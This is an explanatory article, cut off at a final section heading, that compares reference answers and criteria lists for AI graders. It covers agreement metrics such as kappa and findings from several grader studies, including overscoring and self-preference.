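# Reference answers versus criteria lists for AI graders

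## What can an AI grader be given to judge by?

An AI grader is a language model that scores or ranks written responses, usually from another language model but sometimes from a person, such as a student sitting an exam. Research papers also call it a large language model (LLM) judge, an evaluator or a verifier. Every grader receives a question, a response and general instructions. The user can also give it an anchor, which is task-related material to judge by. One kind of anchor is a reference answer, a response to the same question that the user considers correct or good. Another is a criteria list, which states what a response must contain or avoid and which many papers call a rubric or a checklist. Grading with neither of these is called unanchored grading.

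Reference answers and criteria lists cost money because someone has to write them, often from scratch for every question. A faulty one can also make the grades worse. Researchers therefore want to know which kind helps on which tasks, and when a grader needs neither.

### Why models grade other models

Every automatic method is still judged against human verdicts, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 3,600 human judgments to label 1,200 responses, and spent about an hour on each of the 160 finance questions they wrote. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a language model in daily use can produce a few thousand responses in seconds. Much of what models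 now write, such as plans, drafts and calls to other software, never reaches a human reader.

Some outputs are also hard for people to check. A mathematical proof can end in the right number and still contain an invalid step. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) used five annotators with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, to mark 435 proofs by models. In law, trained people disagree about the same text. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on an 18-point scale.

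Benchmark builders average the grades to compare models. A developer can have a model write 16 proofs of the same theorem and keep the one with the highest grade, as Ma and colleagues did. The model can also use the grader's comments to rewrite its answer. The grade can also be the score in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored highly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the same grading software for measurement, for revising the skills of an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) and for training.

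### From word overlap to model graders

Automatic grading began with references. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) recount in *REBEAL* that machine translation researchers have for decades compared a system's output with a human translation. BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) count the words and word sequences that two texts share, so a correct response in different words gets a low score. Badshah and Sajjad (2024) note in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that such scores work poorly when many different responses are acceptable. In 2023 researchers turned to language models that could follow marking instructions. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader of translations with and without a human reference, and the two versions performed similarly. Later that year, Zheng and colleagues systematically studied model graders for chat assistants.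 Most of their questions had no reference answer, though they proposed supplying one for mathematics. Criteria lists spread next. Nagl dates the change in legal benchmarks to 2025, when their builders converged on lists that an expert writes for each task and a model checks responses against. Meanwhile, references have lost some of their authority. In the 2024 round of WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems, the best system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined.

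### One question, three ways to grade it

For example, a basic finance question could be what 1,000 becomes after three years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The sum grows to 1,050, then 1,102.50, then 1,157.63 after rounding. A response of 1,150 would look plausible, but it comes from calculating simple interest, 50 a year for three years.

An unanchored grader has to solve the problem itself. It must recognise that compounding means earning interest on earlier interest, work through the three years, and compare its result with 1,150. If it makes the same mistake as the response, it will pass a wrong answer, and nothing in its instructions will reveal the error. It may also skip the calculation and grade the response on how orderly it looks.

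Given the reference answer 1,157.63, the grader only has to compare two numbers. Krumdick and colleagues explain that a reference helps because the grader no longer needs to find the correct response itself before comparing. The grader still needs some judgment, because it should accept "about 1,158" and reject 1,150. The grades also depend on the reference being correct. If its writer made the simple-interest mistake, a grader that follows the reference will fail every correct response.

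The grader could instead be given the criterion "compounds yearly", which describes the step the response got wrong. If the response shows its working as 50 + 50 + 50, the grader can fail it just by reading it. If the response gives only the figure 1,150, the grader has to work out what compounding would have produced, which is close to grading with no reference or criteria. The same criterion also passes a response that correctly sets up 1,000 × 1.05³ but miscopies the result as 1,175.63. With the criterion "gives 1,157.63", the grader compares two numbers, as it does with the reference answer.

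A criterion may state the answer or leave the grader to work it out, so criteria lists and reference answers overlap. You therefore can't tell from the label "reference" or "criteria" how much of the solution a grader has been given.

A grader applies generic criteria unchanged to every question. One example is "The calculation is accurate", which leaves the grader to work out the whole compound-interest sum. Task-specific criteria are written for one question and can contain anything from a hint to the full solution. A marking scheme is a task-specific list that gives or deducts points for named steps. For a problem about polynomials from the 2025 US olympiad, the scheme that Ma and colleagues used awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two of the polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing two neighbouring zeros in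 a third polynomial, and 2 for proving the lemma that finishes the argument. This scheme gives the grader an outline of the proof, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions. It also shows which steps earn which points, which, as Nagl observes, a model solution does not.

A grader can be given both a reference answer and a criteria list. Ma and colleagues ran each of their graders with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, with both and with neither. Nagl describes a grader for German legal case solutions that scores ten general criteria while comparing each one with a reference solution. If a grader like that does well, someone would have to run it again with the reference or the criteria removed to find out which one helped. Anyone using a criteria list also has to choose how to score it. Rao and Callison-Burch distinguish holistic scoring,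 where the grader weighs all the criteria together and gives one mark, from analytic scoring, where it gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts.

Source material, such as the article behind a summary or the original of a translation, differs from a reference answer or criteria list because it is part of the question, and the response had to be faithful to it. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose graders usually receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a criteria list or a reference, while graders that check summaries or document-based answers also receive the source. An experiment that adds a reference therefore tests something different depending on whether the grader also has the source.

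### Scoring one response or choosing between two

An AI grader can score one response by itself (single grading) or compare two responses to the same question and pick the better one (pairwise grading), declaring a tie if its instructions allow that. Either format works with a reference answer or a criteria list. If the correct answer is 1,157.63 and the two responses are 1,150 and 1,157.63, a pairwise grader with the reference picks the one that matches. It may still choose well without the reference, because the different figures give it a reason to check where the responses diverge. But if the responses are 1,150 and 1,200, a grader without the reference may pick a winner even though both are wrong.

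Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, while grading each response separately takes only 16 grades. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when a user switches grader models. Pairwise graders are also prone to position bias, which means they tend to favour a response because of where it appears. Both Zheng and colleagues and Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Nagl also objects that a preference ranks an exam script among the others but gives no mark that would hold if the other scripts changed.

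Accuracy figures for judging pairs and for judging single responses can't be compared directly. Krumdick and colleagues built every pair from one correct and one incorrect response. The two can differ greatly in quality, which makes choosing between them easier than judging a single response.

### Measuring a grader against experts

An expert label is the human verdict that researchers measure a grader against. It may come from one person or several. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators mark each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, and dropped the 13% of cases that produced no usable consensus.

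The simplest measure is the share of responses on which grader and expert agree, but chance alone produces some agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose experts judge 50 of 100 answers correct and 50 incorrect, and the grader agrees with them on 80. A grader that ignored the answers would agree on about 50, however many it passed, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If 90 of the 100 answers are correct and the grader passes everything, it agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. For marks on a scale, researchers often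 use a weighted kappa, which counts large differences between marks more heavily than small ones.

Balanced accuracy is another way to deal with lopsided labels. Kumar and colleagues define it as the mean of the share of faulty items that the grader flags and the share of sound items that it passes. The grader that passes everything gets 0 on the first share and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5, which is chance. A grader that flags 6 of the 10 faulty answers and passes 81 of the 90 sound ones scores 0.75, the mean of 0.6 and 0.9. This second grader is clearly more useful, even though its plain agreement with the experts is 87%, compared with 90% for the grader that passes everything.

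For numerical marks, mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's mark and the expert's. If experts give three proofs 2, 5 and 7 points out of 7 and the grader gives them 4, 5 and 6, the distances are 2, 0 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 1 point. This doesn't show whether the grader's marks are too high or too low, so Ma and colleagues also average the signed differences, here +2, 0 and −1, which gives about +0.33. A positive average means the grader is overscoring, or tending to give higher marks than experts do. When the grader can only mark answers correct or incorrect, overscoring means it passes wrong answers more often than it fails right ones.

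Many papers report a correlation instead, which measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. Nagl warns that the correlation can be perfect even if every mark is three points too high. Such an error doesn't affect a ranking of models, but it can change who passes an exam.

Human graders' marks also vary. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. Because an average is more stable than one person's marks, a grader can agree with a panel's average more closely than the panel's members agree with each other, without being a better marker than they are.

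### When experts and grader share an answer key

Experts often label responses using a reference answer or marking scheme, and their labels then favour a grader that has the same one. If the reference for the compound-interest question gave 1,150 by mistake, an expert who checked responses against it would label 1,150 correct. A grader with the same reference would agree, and an unanchored grader that worked out 1,157.63 would appear to be wrong. Even a correct reference or scheme can lead both expert and grader to undervalue a valid solution that takes a different route, and their agreement will make the grader look accurate.

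Human annotators are often given the same reference answers as the AI graders, because an answer key makes labelling faster and more consistent. Krumdick and colleagues gave their annotators the same human-written reference answers they gave some of the graders. In Badshah and Sajjad's experiments, three graduate students and the model graders all worked from the question, the reference answer and the response.

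Ma and colleagues tested how much it matters that the grader and the experts share a marking scheme. Their experts had scored the proofs with marking schemes, which they were told to treat as guides rather than rigid checklists. The researchers then gave a grader built on OpenAI's o3 a different scheme for each problem, generated in one run by the same model and prompt as the original and in another by a different model. Both times, the grader's marks moved further from the experts'. The different model may simply have written poorer schemes, but a new scheme from the same model and prompt should be about as good as the original. Part of the original scheme's advantage therefore probably came from the experts having used it.

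It is less certain whether a reference sways human raters. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) split 20 raters into four groups. All of them scored the same 100 machine translations from Chinese, but each group used a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 on a five-point scale. With five raters in a group, some of that spread may reflect strict and lenient individuals, but raters who shared a reference also agreed with each other more than raters who did not. The researchers had chosen sentences whose four references differed most in their similarity to the machine output, so the effect on ordinary text may be smaller. In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) identified potential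 errors in the earlier analyses and found no significant evidence of the bias in a new crowdsourced experiment.

The risk depends on the kind of question. If the answer is a single number that anyone can recompute, a competent expert would reach the same label without the reference, provided the reference is right. The label may depend more on the particular reference when many answers are acceptable, so a gain from giving the grader that reference is better read as an upper estimate.

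## How well does a grader judge answers to questions it cannot solve?

A grader without a reference answer has to solve a question before it can judge a response, while a grader with a correct reference only has to compare the response to it. If this account is right, a reference should help mainly on questions the grader can't solve.

A grader that can't solve a question may pass wrong answers, or fail correct ones because they don't match its own wrong answer. Experiments have found both errors, though most have found that graders pass too many wrong answers.

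For example, one finance question in Krumdick and colleagues' benchmark asks how a telephone lease affects a business's 2023 accounts. The lease runs for two years from 1 April 2023, and the business pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the year's expense is $7,875. Because the business paid only $3,000 in 2023, it must also record $4,875 as owed. A response that gives $3,000 as the expense contains no arithmetic error, so catching the mistake requires knowledge of the accounting rule that spreads the cost over the lease. If the grader has the reference answer, it only has to compare $3,000 with $7,875.

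### How an average hides the weakness

Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers to questions it can solve and on 60% of answers to the rest. If it can solve a share s of the questions, its overall agreement is

0.9s + 0.6(1 − s).

A grader that can solve 80% of the questions gives the right verdict on 84% of answers overall. That figure doesn't show that the grader is right only 60% of the time on the questions it can't solve. When the only verdicts are correct and incorrect, 60% may be little better than chance. On a harder test, where the same grader can solve only 30% of the questions, its overall accuracy drops to 69%.

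People most need graders for harder tests. Benchmark builders look for questions that the best models still fail, because questions that every model solves can't be used to tell models apart. A grader from the same generation of models therefore has to grade answers to many questions it would also fail. Its agreement with experts on an older, easier test is weak evidence of how well it will grade these answers.

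### Graders that sat the test themselves

Krumdick and colleagues could break down the average by whether a grader had solved the question, because their graders had also answered the questions. Six models answered 200 of them, 160 on finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. The 40 came from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set for testing chat assistants. Five of the models then graded the 1,200 responses. The sixth, Google's Gemma 2 2B, was left out because it followed the required output format too inconsistently. Three annotators had judged every response, so the researchers knew which questions each grader had solved. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 68.1% of the finance questions, and the other four graders between 36.3% and 51.9%.

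After dropping responses without a clear human verdict, the researchers had 1,036 responses for single grading and 604 pairs. The graders could reason in writing before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five runs so that an occasional error would rarely decide the outcome. They gave each grader no reference, a reference it had written itself, or one written by a person. They also tried human references edited to be wrong, references taken at random from other questions, and GPT-4o answers that people had judged correct.

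The table gives each grader's kappa with the annotators for choosing the correct response from a pair.

| Grader | Solved, no reference | Solved, own reference | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own reference | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
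| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o scored 0.78 when grading answers to questions it had solved and 0.30 on questions it had failed. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, did no better than chance on the questions it had failed. With a human reference, all five graders scored at least 0.56 on the questions they had failed.

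These figures come from the April 2026 revision of the paper. On questions GPT-4o failed, the first version, from March 2025, reported nearly the same kappas as the revision, with 0.28 for no reference, 0.14 for its own and 0.80 for a human one. On questions it solved, the first version reported 0.51, 0.78 and 0.86. The low score without a reference made a reference look very valuable even where the grader knew the answer. In the revision that gain is much smaller, from 0.78 to 0.92, which fits the idea that a reference mainly replaces the work of solving the question.

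Graders seem to do worse on questions they failed mainly because they lack the correct answer. If those questions were harder to grade for another reason, such as longer answers or a less clear-cut correct one, the graders would still do much worse on them when given a human reference. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa differed by 0.48 between solved and failed questions, but with a human reference the gap fell to 0.09. Llama's gap fell from 0.40 to 0.01, and Phi-4's from 0.75 to 0.16. Yi is an exception, with a gap of about 0.2 either way, but it also graded poorly without a reference on questions it had solved.

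Single grading was harder. On questions they had failed, none of the five graders reached a kappa above 0.18 without a reference, but with a human reference they scored between 0.56 and 0.81. GPT-4o with human references scored lower on questions it had solved (0.59) than on those it had failed (0.81). This is probably because most other models also solve the questions GPT-4o solves, and a few grading errors lower kappa sharply when nearly all the responses are correct. On F1, which doesn't correct for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.86 on solved questions and 0.84 on failed ones. The pairwise figures avoid this problem because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

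### When the grader writes its own reference

An easy remedy would be to have the grader solve the question first and then use its own solution as the reference. On average this seems to work. Across all the questions in single grading, the grader's own reference raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.52 for GPT-4o, from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama, from 0.27 to 0.47 for Phi-4 and from 0.24 to 0.43 for Qwen, while Yi's kappa stayed about the same.

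The table shows a different pattern for pairs. The grader's own reference helped all five graders on questions they had solved, but none of them on questions they had failed, where GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The grader may be treating its own wrong answer as the key, which would give it a reason to choose a response with the same mistake over a correct one. Without a reference, it might have examined the disagreement between the two responses more closely. Most of the drops for individual graders are within the margin of error, and Llama and Qwen improved slightly on failed questions when grading single responses. Still, none of the five did nearly as well with its own reference as with a human one.

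Having a grader write its own reference answer makes its verdicts follow that answer more closely, whether or not the answer is right. The reference is most useful on questions the grader needs the least help to judge.

### Does a reference have to come from a person?

MT-Bench came with reference answers for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and GPT-4 had written them. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

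½ |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ |0 − 3 − 3| = 3.

GPT-4 set this up correctly but calculated the second term, (−1) × (3 − 0), as +3 instead of −3. The terms then cancelled, so the reference gave an area of 0 and placed the three points on one line. A grader that relies on this reference will mark every model that gives the correct answer, 3, as wrong. The researchers corrected all 15 references before running their own experiment.

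Their other kinds of reference help to separate the effect of correctness from that of human authorship. They compared them on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using all five graders. Human references gave a kappa of 0.69, verified GPT-4o references 0.61, random references 0.50, no reference 0.46 and wrong references 0.21. The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the difference between human and verified GPT-4o references may be due to chance. Random references made little difference overall, so the presence of reference-like text doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Wrong references made grading much worse than no reference did, even though they kept much of the style of the human originals.

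A grader that strictly followed a wrong reference would fail nearly every response and score a kappa of about 0. The five graders scored higher than that, mostly because of faulty reasoning, such as stating that a response matched the reference when it didn't. GPT-4o also sometimes overruled the reference, and Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a grader's scores become unreliable when the reference conflicts with its beliefs.

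The human references had an advantage in this experiment because the annotators had used them too. Under their guidelines, annotators were to grade only against the reference. If they spotted an error in it, they were to record the error in a note but enter the verdict as if the reference were right. A response whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference counted as incorrect even if its final answer matched.

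The verified GPT-4o references allow a rough estimate of this advantage, because they were correct but weren't the texts the annotators had worked from. On questions the grader itself had failed, they raised kappa from 0.22 to 0.52, while the human references raised it to 0.57. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the references had a different author and wording. The check isn't fully independent, since annotators had used the human references to decide which GPT-4o answers were correct. But it supports Krumdick and colleagues' advice that if a model writes the references, people should at least verify them.

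### Small graders with references and large graders without

Krumdick and colleagues argue that a small model with the answer can grade better than a large one without it, as one might expect if comparing is much easier than solving. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.52 for GPT-4o with references it had written itself. Qwen is by far the weaker model, and had solved 46.3% of the finance questions.

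The claim doesn't hold for pairs of answers when GPT-4o uses its own references. In the first version of the paper, Qwen with human references had a kappa of 0.56, and GPT-4o with its own references had 0.64. In the revision, their F1 scores are almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.86, while GPT-4o with no reference gets 0.82. Pairs are easier to judge for a grader that lacks the answer, so a user who wants to replace a large model with a small one should test the small model in the format they plan to use.

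*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with single responses. It has 1,000 questions in general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so a grader that guesses gets about 50%. The answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice selections or short pieces of text. The benchmark excludes proofs and open-ended questions. At least two people labelled every response. Twelve models then graded the 2,000 responses both with and without the reference answer.

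Eleven of the twelve models did worse without the reference. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, Qwen3-8B from 94.0% to 75.8%, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, from 93.8% to 80.2%. Half the responses are correct, so chance agreement is 50%, and Qwen3-32B's kappa fell from about 0.92 to 0.58. The smallest Qwen3 model in the comparison, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 81.1% with the reference, slightly higher than the 235-billion-parameter model without one.

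A grader also needs some skill to use a reference, as the Llama results show. With a reference, Llama 3.3 70B gained only 8 points and reached 83.3%, well below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 92.0%. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 44% with or without a reference, which is worse than guessing.

Even good graders make mistakes when comparing a response with the reference answer. Yan and colleagues found that models often marked a response wrong because it listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an algebraic expression unsimplified. Math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, got only 67% of the verdicts right. It did reasonably well on numerical answers, at 85.6%, but was close to guessing on multiple-choice and text answers.

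The researchers also built a harder set of 1,000 responses, each of which had split five strong graders three to two. The graders again had the reference answer, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 72.6%, and the best graders reached 87.9%. GPT-4o did only slightly better than a grader that rejected every response, which would score 70.9% because 709 of the 1,000 are wrong. Yan and colleagues did not intend to include so many wrong responses. They attribute the high share to larger models being more likely to accept wrong answers, which caused the graders to disagree about them.

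More recent graders also gain from references. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 decision models, fast graders meant to replace full language models, on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the correct response from two. With a reference, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically indistinguishable from Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with reasoning switched on. One of the other three, Kev-4B, scored 88.0% overall. It came close to Opus on three of the benchmark's four sources, but on the fourth, code, it scored 79% and Opus scored 98%. A correct program can look quite different from the reference program, so the grader may still have had to work out what each one does. References improved results only on questions with a single correct answer.

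### Why wrong answers pass

Graders tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in all three languages they studied. They first measured how well their graders knew the task, then how the verdicts changed when they added a reference to the prompt and when they moved it. Adding reference information reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme setting. Where they had human labels, the reversals generally brought the grader closer to the human verdict.

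Small graders also err mostly by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the mistakes of the three best small graders were of this kind, though this share depends partly on how many of the responses were wrong. The graders sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the notation or derivation was unusual, which suggests that they were comparing the solutions with what they expected a solution to look like.

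Scores on a scale have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 graders rate responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. The paper's explanation is that most responses seem strong in isolation. A wrong answer to a question the grader can't solve will usually seem strong too, because the grader can't notice its one important flaw.

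A grader is especially likely to miss a mistake that it would make itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average and with every kind of reference, graders passed their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, a bias called self-preference. The difference was largest when the grader had no reference or used one it had written itself, and a human reference reduced it.

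Shared errors alone could produce much of the pattern called self-preference, though a model may also favor its own writing style. A model that spreads the cost of a lease wrongly when it answers will probably make the same mistake when it grades, and so mark its earlier answer correct. Badshah and Sajjad saw no significant self-preference in their experiments, where every grader had a reference answer. They also found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had the reference. If self-preference were mainly a matter of style, a reference answer would do less to remove it.

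Someone who plans to grade without references can test for overscoring. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references first. If the verdicts change a lot when the references are removed, the grader was relying on them. Having the grader also answer the sample questions, as Krumdick and colleagues did, would show whether the verdicts change mostly on questions it gets wrong.

### Does the gap persist with 2026 models?

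Current models can solve many of the questions that GPT-4o and the other graders in the 2025 experiments could not, but the gap remains on questions that a current model can't solve. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a class of solar cell with a large research literature. Some answers are figures from a single paper, while others are medians, counts or trends across many papers.

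Six question-answering systems, all using Qwen3-14B to write their answers, produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records. No annotator had to read a reference answer before labelling a response, so this experiment avoids the problem of experts and the grader sharing an answer key.

Each grader saw the responses alongside the correct answer, the passages and database queries the system had retrieved, or only the question. The kappas were as follows.

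| Grader | Correct answer | Retrieved material | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

When given the correct answer, Opus agreed with the computed labels on 99.4% of responses. Without it, Opus still did much better than both small models, but worse than either of them did with the answer. For trends over time and comparisons between materials, its verdicts without the answer were close to chance, with a kappa of 0.09 or less.

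The comparison somewhat favours the reference. The graders that received the correct answer also received the rule used to set the labels, which specified how close a response had to be, such as within 5% for a median. A grader with only the question had to guess how much rounding to allow. In a test by Kumar and colleagues on 500 pairs, a grader's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with neither the reference nor the source material. They note that correct answers in such a test repeat the reference, which makes them easy to pass.

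Source material alone brought their grader to 0.852, whereas the retrieved passages barely helped Opus. The difference is probably in the material, since no grader can establish a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages or fewer.

With only the question to go on, Opus made mistakes in both directions, passing 11.1% of the wrong answers and failing 30.7% of the correct ones. The small models passed far more of the wrong answers, with Qwen3-8B passing 58.0%. When Han and colleagues used the verdicts to rank the six systems, both small models gave first place to the system that answered from memory without looking anything up, which was right only 4.2% of the time. When given the correct answers, Opus ranked all six systems in the right order.

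Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and make a grader look more accurate than it is. With the retrieved material, Opus estimated the overall accuracy of the six systems at 20.8%, almost the same as the true 20.4%. But out of every 1,000 responses, about 204 were correct, and Opus failed 68 of these, or a third. It also passed 71 of the 796 wrong ones.

Opus was most easily misled by the best of the six systems, which could query the device database and got 52.6% of its answers right. With only the question, Opus passed 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%. For the systems that searched text, it passed only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers. When Opus was also shown the database queries and their results, it caught some faulty queries, including ones that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median, but it still passed 26.0%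 of the wrong answers. With the reference answer, it passed only 0.8%.

GPT-4o had all the information it needed to work out the lease expense in the finance questions it failed, so a better model might get it right. But no model can work out the median efficiency of several hundred devices without their records. Han and colleagues' results therefore don't show how often Opus would fail on problems it could solve from the question alone. Unlike Krumdick and colleagues, they didn't sort the questions by whether the grader could answer them. A grader with access to the device database could compute the answers itself, and it would then be writing its own references. If it wrote the same faulty query as the system it was grading, its calculation would match the wrong answer, and the grader would mark that answer correct.

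## What does a list of criteria settle, and what does it leave to the grader?

A criteria list splits one large judgment into several smaller ones. How much it helps depends on what the grader must do for each criterion, since a criterion may state the answer or leave the grader to work it out. It also depends on how the verdicts are turned into a score.

### From verdicts to a score

In analytic scoring, the grader usually answers yes or no for each criterion. Each criterion i has a weight w_i, and c_i is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

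score = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i.

Suppose four criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and a response misses only the 0.7 item. The weights of the criteria it meets add up to 2.2 out of a total of 2.9, so its score is about 0.76.

The weights fix in advance how much each item matters. A response that misses only the 1.0 item scores 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66, and so does a response that misses both the 0.7 and the 0.3 items. If the 1.0 item was the correct diagnosis and the other two were details, an expert might object to treating these responses as equal, but the formula still gives them the same score. The weights also determine how much a grading error changes the score. Wrongly failing the 0.3 item lowers it by 0.10, and wrongly failing the 1.0 item by 0.34.

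The sum reflects only the listed criteria, so a response can contain every required fact alongside a dangerous false claim and still get full marks. To prevent this, the Autorubric software by Rao and Callison-Burch accepts criteria with negative weights. These lower the sum when a response has the listed fault, but they don't count towards the total weight that the sum is divided by. If the response that scored 0.76 also has a fault weighted −0.5, its score drops to 1.7/2.9, or about 0.59.

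The software also lets a grader answer that it can't assess a criterion. Suppose the grader gives that answer for the criterion weighted 0.9 in the example. If the user has chosen to leave such criteria out, the score is 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. If the user counts them as missed, it is 1.3/2.9, or about 0.45.

In holistic scoring, the grader decides how much weight to give each item. It can deduct more for a fatal omission than fixed weights would, but the mark alone doesn't show which items the response missed. Some graders read the whole list at once and still return a verdict on every item, which takes fewer calls than grading each item separately and doesn't leave the weighting to the grader.

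### What each criterion demands of the grader

Some criteria name a fact that the response must contain. For the telephone-lease question, one could be "states that the business owes $4,875 at the end of 2023". The grader has to find that fact, even if it is worded differently. Other criteria require a correct step without spelling it out, such as "calculates the year's expense correctly", so the grader has to know the accounting rule and do the sum. Many lists also use quality terms such as "clear" or "sound". The grader has to decide what counts as clear, and two experts may decide differently. To judge whether a response is sound, the grader also has to know the subject well enough to notice a flaw.

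A list can supply knowledge the grader lacks when it states the facts to look for. A simple test is whether someone who couldn't answer the question could still apply the criterion. Someone who has never studied accounting can look for $4,875. Rewording the vague criterion as "applies the rule for leases correctly" wouldn't help them, because it doesn't state the rule, but "divides $21,000 evenly over 24 months and counts nine of them in 2023" would.

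Even a list of stated facts has gaps. A response may imply a fact without stating it, or take a valid route that the list's writer didn't foresee. The grader then needs some of the subject knowledge it lacks to recognise that the response is equivalent to what's on the list.

Error rates from investment banking fit this account. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had bankers judge AI agents' work on 24 tasks, such as building a valuation model in a spreadsheet. The bankers judged whether the work met 2,464 criteria, with a median of 104 per task. The researchers sorted the criteria by what a grader has to do and tested four grading systems. Their own system, Gandalf, opens the files and runs its own checks.

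| What the grader has to do | Gandalf's errors | Range over all four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Match a figure to the brief or source data | 4.8% | 4.8–11.8% |
| Recalculate a figure and compare | 7.0% | 7.0–19.3% |
| Check against accounting conventions | 10.9% | 10.9–23.9% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.1–28.8% |
| Judge visual presentation and style | 16.1% | 16.1–25.0% |

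All four systems made the fewest errors when matching figures, more when recalculating them, and still more when applying accounting conventions. Tracing a value across files was among the hardest tasks even though it takes little expertise, so a criterion can also be difficult because the evidence is hard to find.

Dücker and colleagues also tried giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions. The guidance made it stricter but no more accurate overall. Gandalf's F1 score for finding unmet criteria stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 with or without the guidance. They suggest one reason is that many criteria already state the expected value, for example "within ±5% of $102.1bn", so the grader has little use for more knowledge of banking.

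Graders also disagree with each other about judgments of quality. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to reports by AI research assistants. The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of the verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. The comparison had no expert labels, so it doesn't show which grader was right.

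### How accurately do graders apply the criteria?

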